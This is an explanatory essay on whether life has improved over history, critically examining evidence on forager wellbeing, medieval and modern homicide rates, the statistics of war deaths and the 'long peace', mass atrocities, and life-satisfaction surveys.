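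The best-known argument that foragers lived well is that they worked little. The anthropologist Richard Lee reported that the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa worked only 12 to 19 hours a week, but he counted only the time they spent in the bush looking for food. Including tool-making, carrying water, cracking nuts, gathering firewood and caring for children, they worked well over 40 hours. The Ache of Paraguay worked nearly 70. Marshall Sahlins used figures like Lee's to describe foragers as the original affluent society. One of his Australian examples came from an experiment that lasted a few days, with nine adults who had no dependants to feed.

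The corrected figures are still not comparable with a 40-hour job, since an office worker also cooks, shops and looks after children outside those hours. Comparing people within one society is more useful. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* (2024) reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, people who spend more time farming have less leisure. Children in farming societies also generally start work earlier than forager children. Both findings support the idea that farming meant more work, although families with more people to feed may simply farm more.

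There is less evidence on food. Karnofsky traced the claim that foragers are mostly well fed to a textbook that gave no citations for it. He looked at height instead and found that men averaged under 160 cm in six of seven forager societies, compared with 175 cm in the United States. Women averaged under 152 cm in six of seven, compared with 161 cm in the United States. He takes this as a sign of poor nutrition in early childhood, which is reasonable but not certain, because genes also differ between these groups.

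Foragers may well have had less obesity and diabetes than people in rich countries. Karnofsky is more doubtful that the same is true of heart disease and cancer, and he distrusts reports that an observer spent years with a group and saw no cases. Even if one adult in 1,000 died of heart disease each year, an anthropologist who spent two years among 300 adults would probably see no deaths from it.

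Recent foragers are also a poor guide to ancient ones. They live in remote places, and many have traded with farmers or taken up some farming themselves. Ice Age men in Europe averaged about 174 cm, almost as tall as American men today and at least 14 cm taller than the men in most of the societies Karnofsky lists. Karnofsky guesses that life before farming varied about as much from place to place as it did over time, so a single average for those 300,000 years leaves out most of the variation. Scholars nonetheless often treat living foragers as typical of everyone before farming.

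### Did farming make life worse?

The case that foragers lived better than early farmers rests on several kinds of evidence. In many regions, farmers were shorter and had more defects in their tooth enamel. They ate a narrower diet, probably worked more and, once they kept herds, caught new diseases from animals. Nearly all of this evidence supports the same conclusion, which makes it more persuasive than any single study.

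The case against the view that farming worsened health has become stronger since researchers began using DNA and larger samples. Bodies often shrank before farming began, some of the difference in height was genetic, and the first farmers in several regions were no shorter than the people before them. More lesions may even mean that more sick people survived. The growth of farming populations is weak evidence that farmers were healthier, because a population in a Malthusian economy can grow without becoming better off. Women may have had more children, even if each child was no more likely to survive.

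Karnofsky tentatively thinks that life got worse with farming and is best now. He compares foragers mainly with people in developed countries, and relies on evidence about hunger, health and violence. His chart of average quality of life dips with farming partly because of an assumption. He started from income per person, then adjusted the values for the period before farming. He thought most people in that period led nomadic, egalitarian lives, and he counted this as equivalent to four times the income. He calls the adjustment somewhat arbitrary, and says he made sure the adjusted values stayed well below today's.

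The recent studies of height suggest that farming did less harm, and in fewer places, than he assumes, so it seems safer to say that life got worse in many places for a long time than that it got worse everywhere. But the idea of steady progress is doubtful even if farming did no harm. If progress had been steady, thousands of years of farming should have produced clear gains for ordinary people, yet in the 1750s Swedes of any given age could expect to live no longer than foragers of the same age.

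## Comparing everyday violence across eras

Height and lifespan don't show how safe people were from one another, so historians mostly use the homicide rate, the number of killings per 100,000 people per year. This rate leaves out war and assaults that victims survived, although today it tends to rise and fall with other serious violence. It is useful for comparing eras because authorities investigated killings long before they kept statistics, but the long series are mostly European.

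### How historians calculate a medieval rate

When people in medieval England found a body in suspicious circumstances, they sent for the coroner. The local bailiff gathered a jury of respectable men, who heard witnesses and named a suspect, and a clerk wrote a summary. The University of Cambridge's *Medieval Murder Maps* describes these summaries as a combination of detective work and rumour. Jurors sometimes shaped the story to suggest self-defence, but this affects judgments of guilt more than counts of the dead.

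London's surviving rolls cover nine of the years between 1300 and 1340 and list 142 homicides, about 16 a year. To get a rate, historians divide by the population:

homicide rate = (killings per year ÷ population) × 100,000

Nobody knows how many people lived in London then. The Violence Research Centre's *The historical background* gives estimates from 40,000 to 100,000 and settles on about 80,000.

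| Assumed population of London | Killings per year | Homicide rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 16 | 40 |
| 80,000 | 16 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 16 | 16 |

A rate of 20 is 15 to 20 times the rate expected in a British city of that size today, so even the lowest figure in the table is at least 12 times the modern one. The choice of population estimate matters more for comparisons within the Middle Ages. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner 2003) describes a court that sat in London in 1278 and listed 145 homicides from the previous 25 years, or about six a year. If London had 40,000 inhabitants, that is a rate of 15. London may have become more violent by the early 14th century, or the two kinds of record may have captured different shares of the killings.

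Rates for small towns are even less stable. Oxford had about 7,000 inhabitants, so one extra killing a year raised its rate by 14 per 100,000. Cambridge researchers put the rate at 60 to 75, while an older, often quoted estimate is 110. According to *Hard numbers*, a critique of the evidence for Europe's decline in violence, the older estimate used six years of records but left out the two with the fewest killings. Oxford was also unusual because about 1,500 of its inhabitants were students, all male and mostly between 14 and 21.

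The critique finds the same preference for high figures elsewhere. One historian calculated homicide rates of 20 to 65 for medieval Nuremberg after dropping every year without a recorded killing, assuming their records were incomplete. But many of those years had entries for other crimes. Including those years lowers the average to 7.5. Population estimates can cause equally large errors. For Sussex in the late 16th century, replacing an old estimate of 28,000 people with a newer one of 103,000 cuts the rate from 10.1 to 3.0.

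Other errors make the past look too peaceful. A comparison of Amsterdam court records with reports on dead bodies suggests that a suspect may have been brought to court in as few as 10 percent of homicides. Most early estimates in Eisner's collection come from court records. As courts became better at catching killers, they recorded a larger share of homicides, which would hide part of any real decline.

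### The decline in Europe

Manuel Eisner, a criminologist at Cambridge, collected about 390 local estimates from more than ninety publications and combined them with national statistics, which in most countries begin in the 19th century. The table shows his averages for five regions. An asterisk marks averages of fewer than five estimates.

| Homicides per 100,000 per year | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
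|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | 56* |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 11 | 32* |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 8* | 9 |
| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Across all the regions, the average homicide rate fell from 32 in the 13th and 14th centuries to 11 in the 17th, 3.2 in the 18th and 1.4 in the 20th. Homicide seems to have fallen first in England and the Low Countries. England has almost no usable records between the late 14th and mid-16th centuries, so nobody can say when its decline began. In Amsterdam the rate may have halved during the 16th century, from about 40 to 20. Sweden's rate started falling around 1620 and fell much faster, to 1.3 by 1754. Italy's rate did not fall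 steeply until the mid-19th century, and in the early 1880s it was still 45 in the district of Palermo, compared with less than 4 around Milan.

Some of the changes in the table come from changes in the type of record used. The apparent fall in Germany and Switzerland after 1400 probably reflects a switch from lists of banished suspects, many of whom had fled without a trial, to records of trials.

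There were also long reversals. Homicide rose sharply in England, Scandinavia and France between the 1580s and the 1610s. It rose again across most of Western Europe from the 1950s, when rates were the lowest on record, until the early 1990s.

*Hard numbers* concludes that nobody has yet proved a decline in violence since the late Middle Ages, but it accepts that violence fell during the 17th and 18th centuries in places with good records, including London, Amsterdam, Stockholm and Frankfurt. That distinction seems right. If the medieval average of 32 is three times too high, as the old Sussex figure was, the true rate was about 11, the same as Eisner's average for the 17th century. The decline before the 17th century would then disappear, but the later decline would remain, because 11 is still about eight times the 20th-century average.

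### How much of the fall is due to better medicine?

A homicide rate counts only the victims who died, so it falls when doctors save more of the wounded, even if people attack one another just as often. Medieval coroners noted how long victims survived, so historians can estimate the size of this effect. The historian Eric Monkkonen proposed that modern medicine could have saved few of the victims who died within an hour or two, but the vast majority of those who lived for more than a day before dying.

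The London rolls record the time of death for 139 victims. Of these, 55 died within two hours, 30 died later on the first day, and 54 lived longer than a day, some for weeks. If modern hospitals had saved everyone who survived the first day, London's rate would have been about 12 instead of 20. If they had saved everyone who survived the first two hours, it would have been about 8. Better medicine could therefore account for roughly 40 to 65 percent of the difference between the medieval and modern rates, but not all of it, because even a rate of 8 is several times the modern one.

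The timing also limits how much of the decline in homicide medicine can explain. Most historians think medicine made little difference to a wounded person's chances of survival before the late 19th century, and by then homicide in northern Europe had already fallen most of the way. Medicine matters more for recent trends. One estimate is that without the medical advances since 1960, the United States would have had 45,000 to 70,000 homicides a year instead of 15,000 to 20,000. That estimate depends on how many assaults people report, because a rise in reports of minor assaults makes the average assault look less deadly. Hoffman notes in *Have Americans Become Less Violent Since 1980?* that a similar analysis for Canada, using attempted homicides, found no fall in deadliness.

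Weapons have changed as well. Knives and swords accounted for 68 percent of the London killings, and a modern attacker with a gun can kill more easily. Nobody knows how far deadlier weapons offset better medicine.

### Why did killing become rarer?

Most of the decline in homicide came from fewer deadly fights between men. In London, 31 percent of homicides happened on a Sunday, and 77 percent happened between early evening and the first hours after curfew, when men were drinking, gambling and carrying knives. In Eisner's data, women were only 7 percent of victims before 1600, when the overall homicide rate was about 30 per 100,000 people, and 27 percent in the 18th century, when the rate was about 3. The number of men killed per 100,000 people fell from about 28 to 2, while the number of women fell from about 2 to 0.8. The figures for women's share of victims come from only about thirty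 estimates, but a good explanation of the decline should account for why men killed each other in public much less often.

The most influential explanation comes from the sociologist Norbert Elias, who developed it in the 1930s. He thought two changes had made Europeans more self-controlled. Kings took away the nobles' power to fight private wars, and nobles at court got ahead through manners and patience instead. Trade also made people dependent on long chains of buyers and sellers, so losing one's temper was bad for business. Restraint became a habit, first among the elite and then among everyone else.

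Changes in the law fit the part of this theory about the state. In late 14th-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an honourable manslaughter, and Oechen paid the victim's family and went on living respectably. Between about 1480 and 1530 the city stopped accepting honour as an excuse. Over the next century, courts across continental Europe replaced payments between families with punishment.

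But strong government alone does not explain where homicide fell. It fell early in the Low Countries, which never had a powerful central state, and in England, which had a small bureaucracy and few soldiers. Italian cities remained violent despite having as many as one policeman for every 145 people. Eisner thinks that trust in the state matters more than its power to coerce. In colonial New England, for example, homicide fell steeply without stronger courts or better policing, as settlers united against common enemies. Eisner's explanation is plausible, but trust in a 17th-century government is very hard to measure.

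Other explanations emphasise culture. Protestant churches taught people to examine their consciences, and schools and workshops trained them to sit still and keep to a timetable. Eisner's lecture slides, *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los homicidios*, test a related idea by comparing homicide rates with the number of books printed per person between 1450 and 1800. Book production statistically accounted for 54 percent of the variation in homicide rates. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost anything that grew over those 350 years, including trade and literacy, would also be associated with falling homicide.

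The rise in violence after the 1950s is a problem for any explanation that relies only on states and markets, since both were expanding at the time. Eisner, in *Modernity Strikes Back?*, suggests that ideals of how to live had changed. He admits in his 2003 review that most explanations of the long decline came after the fact. The decline is much better established than its causes, so it is hard to predict whether it will last.

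### Homicide today

The United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions* puts the world homicide rate at 5.1 per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015. The rate for women fell half as fast as the rate for men. Latin America and the Caribbean had the highest regional rate, 19.3, followed by sub-Saharan Africa with 11.7. Eastern and South-Eastern Asia had the lowest, 0.9. UNODC (2023), the United Nations drugs and crime office, estimates that Europe's rate was 2.2 in 2021 and warns that data for Africa and Asia are still limited.

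Today's average homicide rate in Latin America and the Caribbean is about the same as the central estimate for 14th-century London. Serious attacks may be more common there than they were in medieval London, because modern hospitals save some victims who would once have died, though guns make each attack more dangerous. There is good evidence that Western Europeans are safer from murder than their ancestors were. The same may be true of Latin Americans, but the region has no comparable medieval record, and the European data cannot show it.

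Even the shorter worldwide comparisons depend on thin data. Baten, Bierman and colleagues' cross-country homicide figures start only in 1820. In *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, Karnofsky wanted a world rate for earlier centuries but found long series only for a few European countries and the United States, so he guessed that homicide began to fall everywhere else in the early 19th century.

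### Violence before written records

Archaeologists studying prehistoric violence look for arrowheads lodged in bone and for broken skulls. A fracture with no sign of healing suggests that the person died soon afterwards, while a healed one shows that they survived. Many killings leave no trace on the skeleton. Only about 35 percent of the London victims had been struck mainly on the head, so an archaeologist who counted skull injuries would miss most of them. Falls and damage after burial can also be mistaken for violence, which would make the count too high.

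Skeletons show what share of deaths were violent, which is different from the yearly rate of violent death. Where life expectancy is 29, about 3.4 percent of people die each year, so violence that causes 3 percent of deaths kills about 100 people per 100,000 per year. With today's life expectancy of about 74, the same 3 percent would kill about 40 per 100,000.

The other main source is anthropologists' studies of small societies without a state. Pinker used both kinds of evidence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) to argue that early people killed one another at far higher rates than modern people do, and that violence has declined over millennia. Critics object that his sites are not a fair sample, because archaeologists are more likely to study and publish a cemetery full of wounded skeletons than an ordinary one. They also object to combining mobile foragers with settled villagers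 and farmers, who had stores and land to fight over. Some of the groups anthropologists studied had also come into conflict with colonists or acquired their weapons, so their death rates may not represent life before states.

Small numbers make the problem worse. Suppose an anthropologist follows a group of 150 people for ten years, and one raid kills three of them. The violent death rate is 3 ÷ (150 × 10), or 200 per 100,000 per year, about forty times the present world homicide rate. If such raids happen only once in fifty years, the long-run rate is 40 per 100,000 per year. An anthropologist who arrived in a quiet decade would record a rate of zero. Averaging many groups solves this only if researchers are as likely to include quiet groups as violent ones.

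Estimates of violence based on large collections of skeletons are less sensitive to a single raid. The economic historians Baten and Steckel cite an early example from 1969, in which Stewart and Quade examined wounds on more than 1,400 prehistoric skulls from several parts of North America. Even in a large sample, though, counts of skull wounds include injuries that people survived and omit killings that left the skull intact.

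Comparisons with the present also need to count the same kinds of death. A death in a raid counts towards a small society's total, so the modern figure should include deaths in war as well as homicides. Karnofsky concludes that violent death rates are still solidly lower today than among very early humans. This is probably right, but it depends on a rough estimate. He assumed 100 homicides per 100,000 people per year before the 13th century, about three times Eisner's average for late medieval Europe.

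Rates of violence between the time of early foragers and the first European court records are mostly unknown. Karnofsky thinks violent death rates probably rose before they fell, which would mean that the earliest societies were not the most violent. Rates can also change quickly. Among European colonists in New England, the homicide rate was over 100 per 100,000 adults before 1637, between seven and nine for the next four decades, and about one by the end of the 18th century. Because rates can change that much in less than two centuries, a few cemeteries thousands of years apart cannot show whether violence declined steadily in between.

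## Comparing wars and mass killing when a few events dominate

Homicide rates change slowly because each killing adds very little to the total, but deaths in war come mostly from a few very large wars. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) analysed 570 wars between 1816 and 2007. They killed an average of about 80,000 people each in battle, but fewer than 9 percent of them killed more than that. The Second World War alone accounts for more than a third of the deaths.

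In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades since the Second World War the long peace. Steven Pinker sees them as part of a much older decline in violence. Several statisticians reply that a quiet period of this length could easily be luck.

### Why decades of quiet prove little

War sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large wars account for much of the total, so the average settles slowly or never as more wars are counted. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset illustrates this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). If Americans' heights varied as much as the sizes of wars, around the same average as now, 180 million Americans would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who walked past thousands of the short ones might wrongly conclude that giants no longer existed.

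Clauset describes the sizes of large wars with a power law:

share of wars that kill at least x people = (x / m)^−(α − 1)

Here m is the smallest size to which the law applies, and the exponent α measures how quickly larger wars become rarer. Clauset estimates α at 1.53, which means that about 30 percent of the wars above any given size are at least ten times that size. Out of 100 wars that kill at least 10,000 people, about 30 kill at least 100,000, nine kill at least a million, and two or three kill at least ten million. Because wars become only about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, the largest wars account for most of the deaths.

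Such wars are also far apart. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. Those that killed at least 5 million began 93 years apart on average. If they start at random and at a constant rate, the chance of going t years without one is e^(−t/93), which is 52 percent for 60 years and 42 percent for 80.

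Pinker uses similar reasoning about the world wars. GiveWell's *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?* quotes him calling them "horrifically unlucky samples" from a distribution with a very wide range. But if chance could explain two world wars in 25 years, it could also explain the quiet decades that followed.

### Clauset's test of the long peace

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that wars start at random at a constant rate, and that their sizes follow a power law. Such a process is stationary, meaning its rules do not change over time. Clauset tested the idea on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths.

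Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated many histories, keeping each war's starting year but drawing its size at random from the whole record. In 62 percent of the simulated histories, some period of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars.

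That figure counts a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years. Someone who had a reason to expect a change around 1940 would test only the years since then, which look more unusual. Twenty-four large wars in 181 years is about 8.5 per 64 years. At that constant rate, a particular 64-year period would have five or fewer about 15 percent of the time, which is still too often to rule out luck.

The choice of earlier period matters too. Ten of the 19 large wars before 1940 began between 1914 and 1939, which leaves nine in the 91 years before that, or one every ten years. So large wars have been much rarer since 1940 than in the era of the world wars, but only slightly rarer than in the 19th century.

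Clauset also simulated the future and found that if large wars continue at the post-1940 rate, it would take about 100 more years for the peace to become statistically significant, meaning quieter than 95 percent of simulated histories. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years and says that a model with information about who fights, where and why might shorten the wait.

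A test that needs another century to detect a real change could easily miss one that has already happened. Clauset accepts this and concludes only that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic. He has no explanation for why the pattern has stayed so stable while populations, weapons, trade and the number of states have changed so much.

### The risk of another war as large as the Second World War

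Clauset's estimates give a rough probability of another war with at least 16.6 million battle deaths, the toll his data give for the Second World War:

1. Of the 95 wars, 51 had at least 7,061 battle deaths, so a new war has a 54 percent chance of reaching that size.
2. Of the wars that do, a share of (16,634,907 / 7,061)^−0.53, or about 1.6 percent, reach the size of the Second World War.
3. A new war therefore has about a 0.9 percent chance of becoming that large.
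4. At one war every 1.91 years, about 52 wars begin per century. The expected number of wars this large is 0.46, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.46), or about 37 percent.

This result is very sensitive to the exponent, which has a standard error of 0.07. An exponent of 1.60 gives a risk of 23 percent, and 1.46 gives 55 percent. Clauset fitted the model to many resampled versions of the record and reports 43 percent. His figure is higher partly because lowering the exponent increases the risk more than an equal rise reduces it.

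All these figures assume that the odds of a large war have not changed since 1823, which is the point in dispute. They also cover only battle deaths, while Cirillo and Taleb put the total toll of the Second World War at about 73 million. The calculation doesn't account for nuclear weapons, which could kill far more civilians than soldiers but may also have deterred large wars. Still, if the odds have not changed, another war of this size within a century is quite likely, and eighty years without one is weak evidence that they have.

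Past averages can also understate the danger. Suppose each war had a 1 in 200 chance of killing a billion people. A record of 100 wars would have a 61 percent chance of containing no such war, and its average death toll would then leave out the 5 million expected deaths per war that this risk adds.

Cirillo and Taleb tried to correct for this. Their data fit a distribution with an infinite average, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than exist. They therefore converted each death toll Y, adjusted to today's population, to a scale with no upper limit:

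Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

L is the smallest toll they included and H is the world's population, 7.2 billion. Z is almost the same as Y for most wars, but grows without limit as Y approaches H. They fitted a distribution to Z and then converted the results back. For conflicts with an adjusted toll of at least 145,000, the estimated true average was 36.9 million deaths, while the recorded average was 17.7 million.

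They repeated the analysis on 100,000 samples with up to a tenth of the larger conflicts removed, and the tail remained extremely heavy in over 99 percent of them. But the doubled average assumes that the same pattern continues up to wars that kill nearly everyone, and no conflict in their data killed more than 19 percent of humanity. Raising the average is therefore right, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

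### Did wars change after 1945?

Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the frequency of conflicts since 1500. Their evidence supports their statement that "present data are not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence", but not their claim elsewhere that humanity has been "as violent as usual". The political scientist Bear Braumoeller compared the sizes of wars before and after 1945 and could not rule out that the same power law applied to both periods. But with so few large wars, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

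Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, did find a change point, a year after which the sizes of wars follow a different distribution. The most likely year was 1950. They also used 95 wars between states, but modelled wars of every size instead of only the largest. Cunen and Hjort (2020) report in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* that the later wars have a lower median size and a lighter tail.

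The date when the long peace began is uncertain. PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* describes the group's first analysis, which pointed to 1965. Nils Lid Hjort told Apollon, a research magazine at the University of Oslo, that the Korean War was the best guess but that the change could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

A simple count shows why the result is plausible. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), Clauset, Walter and colleagues count 38 wars between states since 1946. At most five of them, or 13 percent, were large by Clauset's definition, compared with about a third of the earlier wars. If every war had the same one-in-four chance of being large, five or fewer of 38 would be large about 6 percent of the time, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

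In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) allowed for several change points and included civil and colonial wars. They first tested their methods on simulated wars, because standard methods often find false changes in heavy-tailed data. In the best-known data set they found two changes, one just before the First World War and one just after the Second. Another data set gave less clear results.

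They see this as support for the long peace, mainly because the years from about 1910 to 1950 were so violent. That fits Clauset's counts of large wars. Wars probably did become less deadly after the world wars, but the evidence that they are less deadly now than in the 19th century is much weaker.

### Counting deaths or dividing by population

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice between raw deaths and deaths relative to world population. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the An Lushan rebellion in 8th-century China killed 13 million people and the Second World War killed 73 million. But the rebellion killed a larger share of the people alive at the time, 5.4 percent compared with 3.2 percent.

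Dividing deaths by world population also changes the apparent trend. Van Weezel tried each year from 1859 to 1970 as a turning point and estimated the probability that larger wars had since become a smaller share of all wars. With raw deaths, the average probability across different sizes of war never rose above 37 percent. With deaths divided by world population, it was above 66 percent for every turning point from 1940 onwards and highest for 1947.

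Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population creates a decline as population grows, even if wars stay the same. A million war deaths would have been about 43 per 100,000 people worldwide in the early 1940s, but only 14 in 2015. He thinks the adjustment makes sense only if more people in one country mean more deaths in wars elsewhere, for example, if a larger Canadian population would make a war in Yemen deadlier.

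According to lecture notes by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, Braumoeller preferred to count wars per pair of states that were able to fight each other. Clauset warns that this can also create a decline in the measured rate of war, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs, and 200 states form 19,900. Counting only pairs that could realistically fight reduces the problem but does not remove it.

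Clauset's objection is a good one for judging whether states have become less likely to fight large wars. Raw deaths are the better measure of that, and they provide only weak evidence of a decline. But a person's risk of dying in battle matters more for comparing eras, and it has probably fallen since the 1940s, partly because the population has grown much faster than the size of wars.

### How a small war becomes a large one

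Clauset, Walter and colleagues studied how wars grow, using estimates of battle deaths in each year from 1946 to 2008. They divided a war's deaths in each year by its deaths the year before to get an escalation factor. If a war kills 1,000 people in its first year and deaths rise tenfold in each of the next two years, it kills 111,000 people in three years, compared with 3,000 if it had not escalated.

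Tenfold and even hundredfold increases in a war's yearly deaths were about as common as decreases of the same size, but the increases add more deaths than the decreases remove. If a war that killed 1,000 people this year is equally likely to become ten times more or ten times less deadly, the expected toll for next year is (10,000 + 100) / 2, or 5,050. A few wars that escalate repeatedly can therefore account for most of the deaths. When Clauset and colleagues left escalation out of their model, it did not produce wars as large as the real ones.

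Civil wars tended to become less intense once they were very large, while wars between states could still escalate further. The evidence on wars between states is limited because only 18 lasted long enough to measure a change. If the finding is right, the number of wars that begin is a poor guide to how dangerous war is, since a minor war between states can still become catastrophic.

The same paper shows that tests of wars between states leave out a large number of deaths in civil wars. The 191 civil wars since 1946 averaged about 21,000 battle deaths each, or about 4 million in total, compared with about 3.5 million in the 38 wars between states.

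### Adding massacres and famines

Battle deaths exclude most of the people whom governments and armies have killed. Karnofsky wanted a single violent death rate for each century, so he used the death tolls in Matthew White's *Atrocities*, a book on the hundred deadliest episodes in history. White includes wars, massacres, slave trades and some famines. Karnofsky spread each death toll evenly over the years of the episode and divided by world population. The table shows some of the results he published on his blog, Cold Takes.

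| Century | Deaths per 100,000 people per year | Deadliest episode (share of the century's deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 12.6 | Three Kingdoms of China (88%) |
| 8th | 37.6 | An Lushan rebellion (90%) |
| 12th | 11.2 | Fang La rebellion (40%) |
| 13th | 98.0 | Genghis Khan's conquests (90%) |
| 14th | 54.7 | Timur's conquests (56%) |
| 15th | 20.8 | Timur's conquests (29%) |
| 16th | 30.4 | Atlantic slave trade (30%) |
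| 17th | 104.9 | Fall of the Ming dynasty (48%) |
| 18th | 33.3 | Famines in British India (34%) |
| 19th | 44.6 | Taiping rebellion (36%) |
| 20th | 81.1 | Second World War (33%) |

There is no clear trend after the 13th century. Karnofsky checked whether the boundaries between centuries mattered by calculating the rate for every possible 100-year period since 1500, and got much the same result.

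The ranking of centuries depends heavily on a few uncertain death tolls. White estimates that Genghis Khan's conquests killed 40 million people, while another estimate is 11 to 15 million, which would lower the 13th-century rate from 98 to about 40. If that lower estimate were right and the toll for the fall of the Ming, which relies on census records, were twice the true number, the 20th century would be the bloodiest in the table.

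Death tolls based on Chinese census records are especially unreliable, because a government that lost control of a region also stopped counting its taxpayers. White first estimated that the An Lushan rebellion killed 36 million people, the number missing from the census, but later reduced the estimate to 13 million. For the Three Kingdoms, Cirillo and Taleb use 38 million deaths, or almost 19 percent of the world population, while the rate in Karnofsky's table implies little more than 1 percent. Using their figure would raise the table's 3rd-century rate from about 13 to 190, far above that of any other century. According to *Organized violence as a never-ending story?*, Pinker himself has written that nobody will ever really know which century was the worst.

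White's selection also makes early centuries look safer. He chose the hundred episodes with the most deaths, so an ancient episode had to kill a much larger share of humanity to qualify. This bias and missing records probably explain some of the low rates before the 13th century. Karnofsky doubts that historians have overlooked episodes as large as the worst ones in the table, though they could easily have missed many smaller ones.

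The economist David Roodman raised another objection in a comment on GiveWell's blog. Most people would not call the great famines under Stalin and Mao violence, even though government policy caused them. Leaving out every death that White attributes to the two regimes, including executions, would lower the 20th-century rate from 81 to about 57. A consistent comparison would also have to leave out the famines in British India, which would lower the 18th-century rate from 33 to about 22.

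Adding homicide makes the past look more violent. If the European homicide rates that Eisner collected had applied worldwide, the 13th-century total would rise from 98 to 130 and the 20th-century total only from 81 to about 83. Karnofsky's much higher guess for homicide before the 13th century would raise the 12th-century total from 11 to 111. He could then see no clear trend from about 500 BC until at least the 18th century. In 2015 he guessed that the total had probably fallen, but he later called even that unclear.

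Larger wars and atrocities could have offset most of the fall in everyday killing. The two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao killed about 140 million people. Averaged over the twentieth century, that is about 50 deaths per 100,000 people per year, more than the average homicide rate of late medieval Europe.

### Armed conflict in 2025

The most recent figures, from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026), show 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since the data begin in 1946. The programme counts a conflict once it causes 25 battle-related deaths in a year. Eight of the 65 were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen reached 1,000 battle-related deaths, the programme's threshold for a war.

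About 244,600 people died in organised violence that year, or about 3 per 100,000 people worldwide. At least 94,700 of them died in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500, more than five times as many as in 2024, an increase due mainly to massacres in Sudan. Fighting between groups such as drug cartels killed about 14,500. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) uses data from the same programme but gives a total of more than 255,000.

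These numbers undermine some earlier optimism. *Resources*, a news item written when battle deaths were much lower, reports the political scientist Joshua Goldstein's claim that the previous decade had fewer war deaths than any time in the last century. But one bad year is no better evidence of a lasting change than a few good decades are. The increase in conflicts between states is worrying mainly because any of them could escalate.

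The 2025 rate of 3 per 100,000 is not directly comparable with White's 81 for the 20th century, because the Uppsala programme counts only people who die in fighting or deliberate attacks, while White also counts many who died of hunger and disease. But the difference is too large for definitions alone to explain, and organised violence in 2025 killed fewer people than homicide, which has a world rate of about 5. A 100-year average could still be far higher, because a single war that killed the same share of humanity as the Second World War would add about 27 deaths per 100,000 a year to it, nine times the 2025 rate.

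## Comparing how people felt about their lives

Death rates, wages and war records describe what happened to people, but not how they felt about it. People who live longer and earn more than their ancestors did are not necessarily happier. The direct way to find out is to ask them, and researchers have asked a consistent question for less than seventy years.

### What surveys ask

Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. In 1959 the psychologist Hadley Cantril asked Americans to imagine a ladder, with the worst possible life for them at 0 and the best at 10, and say where they stood. The Eurobarometer, a survey of European Union countries, dates from the early 1970s, and the World Values Survey from 1981. The Gallup World Poll, which uses Cantril's ladder and covers the most countries, began in 2005.

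Mood is what people feel over a short period. Researchers usually measure it by asking how often people felt certain emotions yesterday or in the past week, as *Economic development and emotional well-being* explains. Gallup's worldwide data on mood go back only about twenty years.

Life satisfaction and mood can have different causes. In *International evidence on happiness and social media*, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) compared national averages, adjusting for differences in social support, freedom, generosity and corruption. People in richer and healthier countries rated their lives more highly, but did not report more laughter, enjoyment or interest.

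Nobody can ask people from the eighteenth century how they felt about their lives. Some of their letters and diaries survive, but few people could write, and none of those who could rated their lives on a common scale. Even the oldest people alive today were born in the twentieth century, and they may misremember their early years.

### Satisfaction and mood today

Between 2023 and 2025, average life satisfaction on the ladder ranged from 7.8 in Finland to 1.4 in Afghanistan. Costa Rica came fourth with 7.4, ahead of the much richer United States with 6.8. Helliwell and colleagues compared 136 countries' averages with those for 2006–2010 and found significant rises in 79 countries and significant falls in 41. Most of the largest gains were in Central and Eastern Europe. Among Western industrial countries, life satisfaction fell significantly in 15 and rose significantly in only four.

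People under 25 have become more satisfied in 85 of the 136 countries, but their average has fallen by 0.86 points in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* suggests that heavy social media use is contributing to the fall in youth well-being in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. But young people elsewhere use social media in similar ways, and Helliwell and colleagues conclude that this use does not account for the size of the drop.

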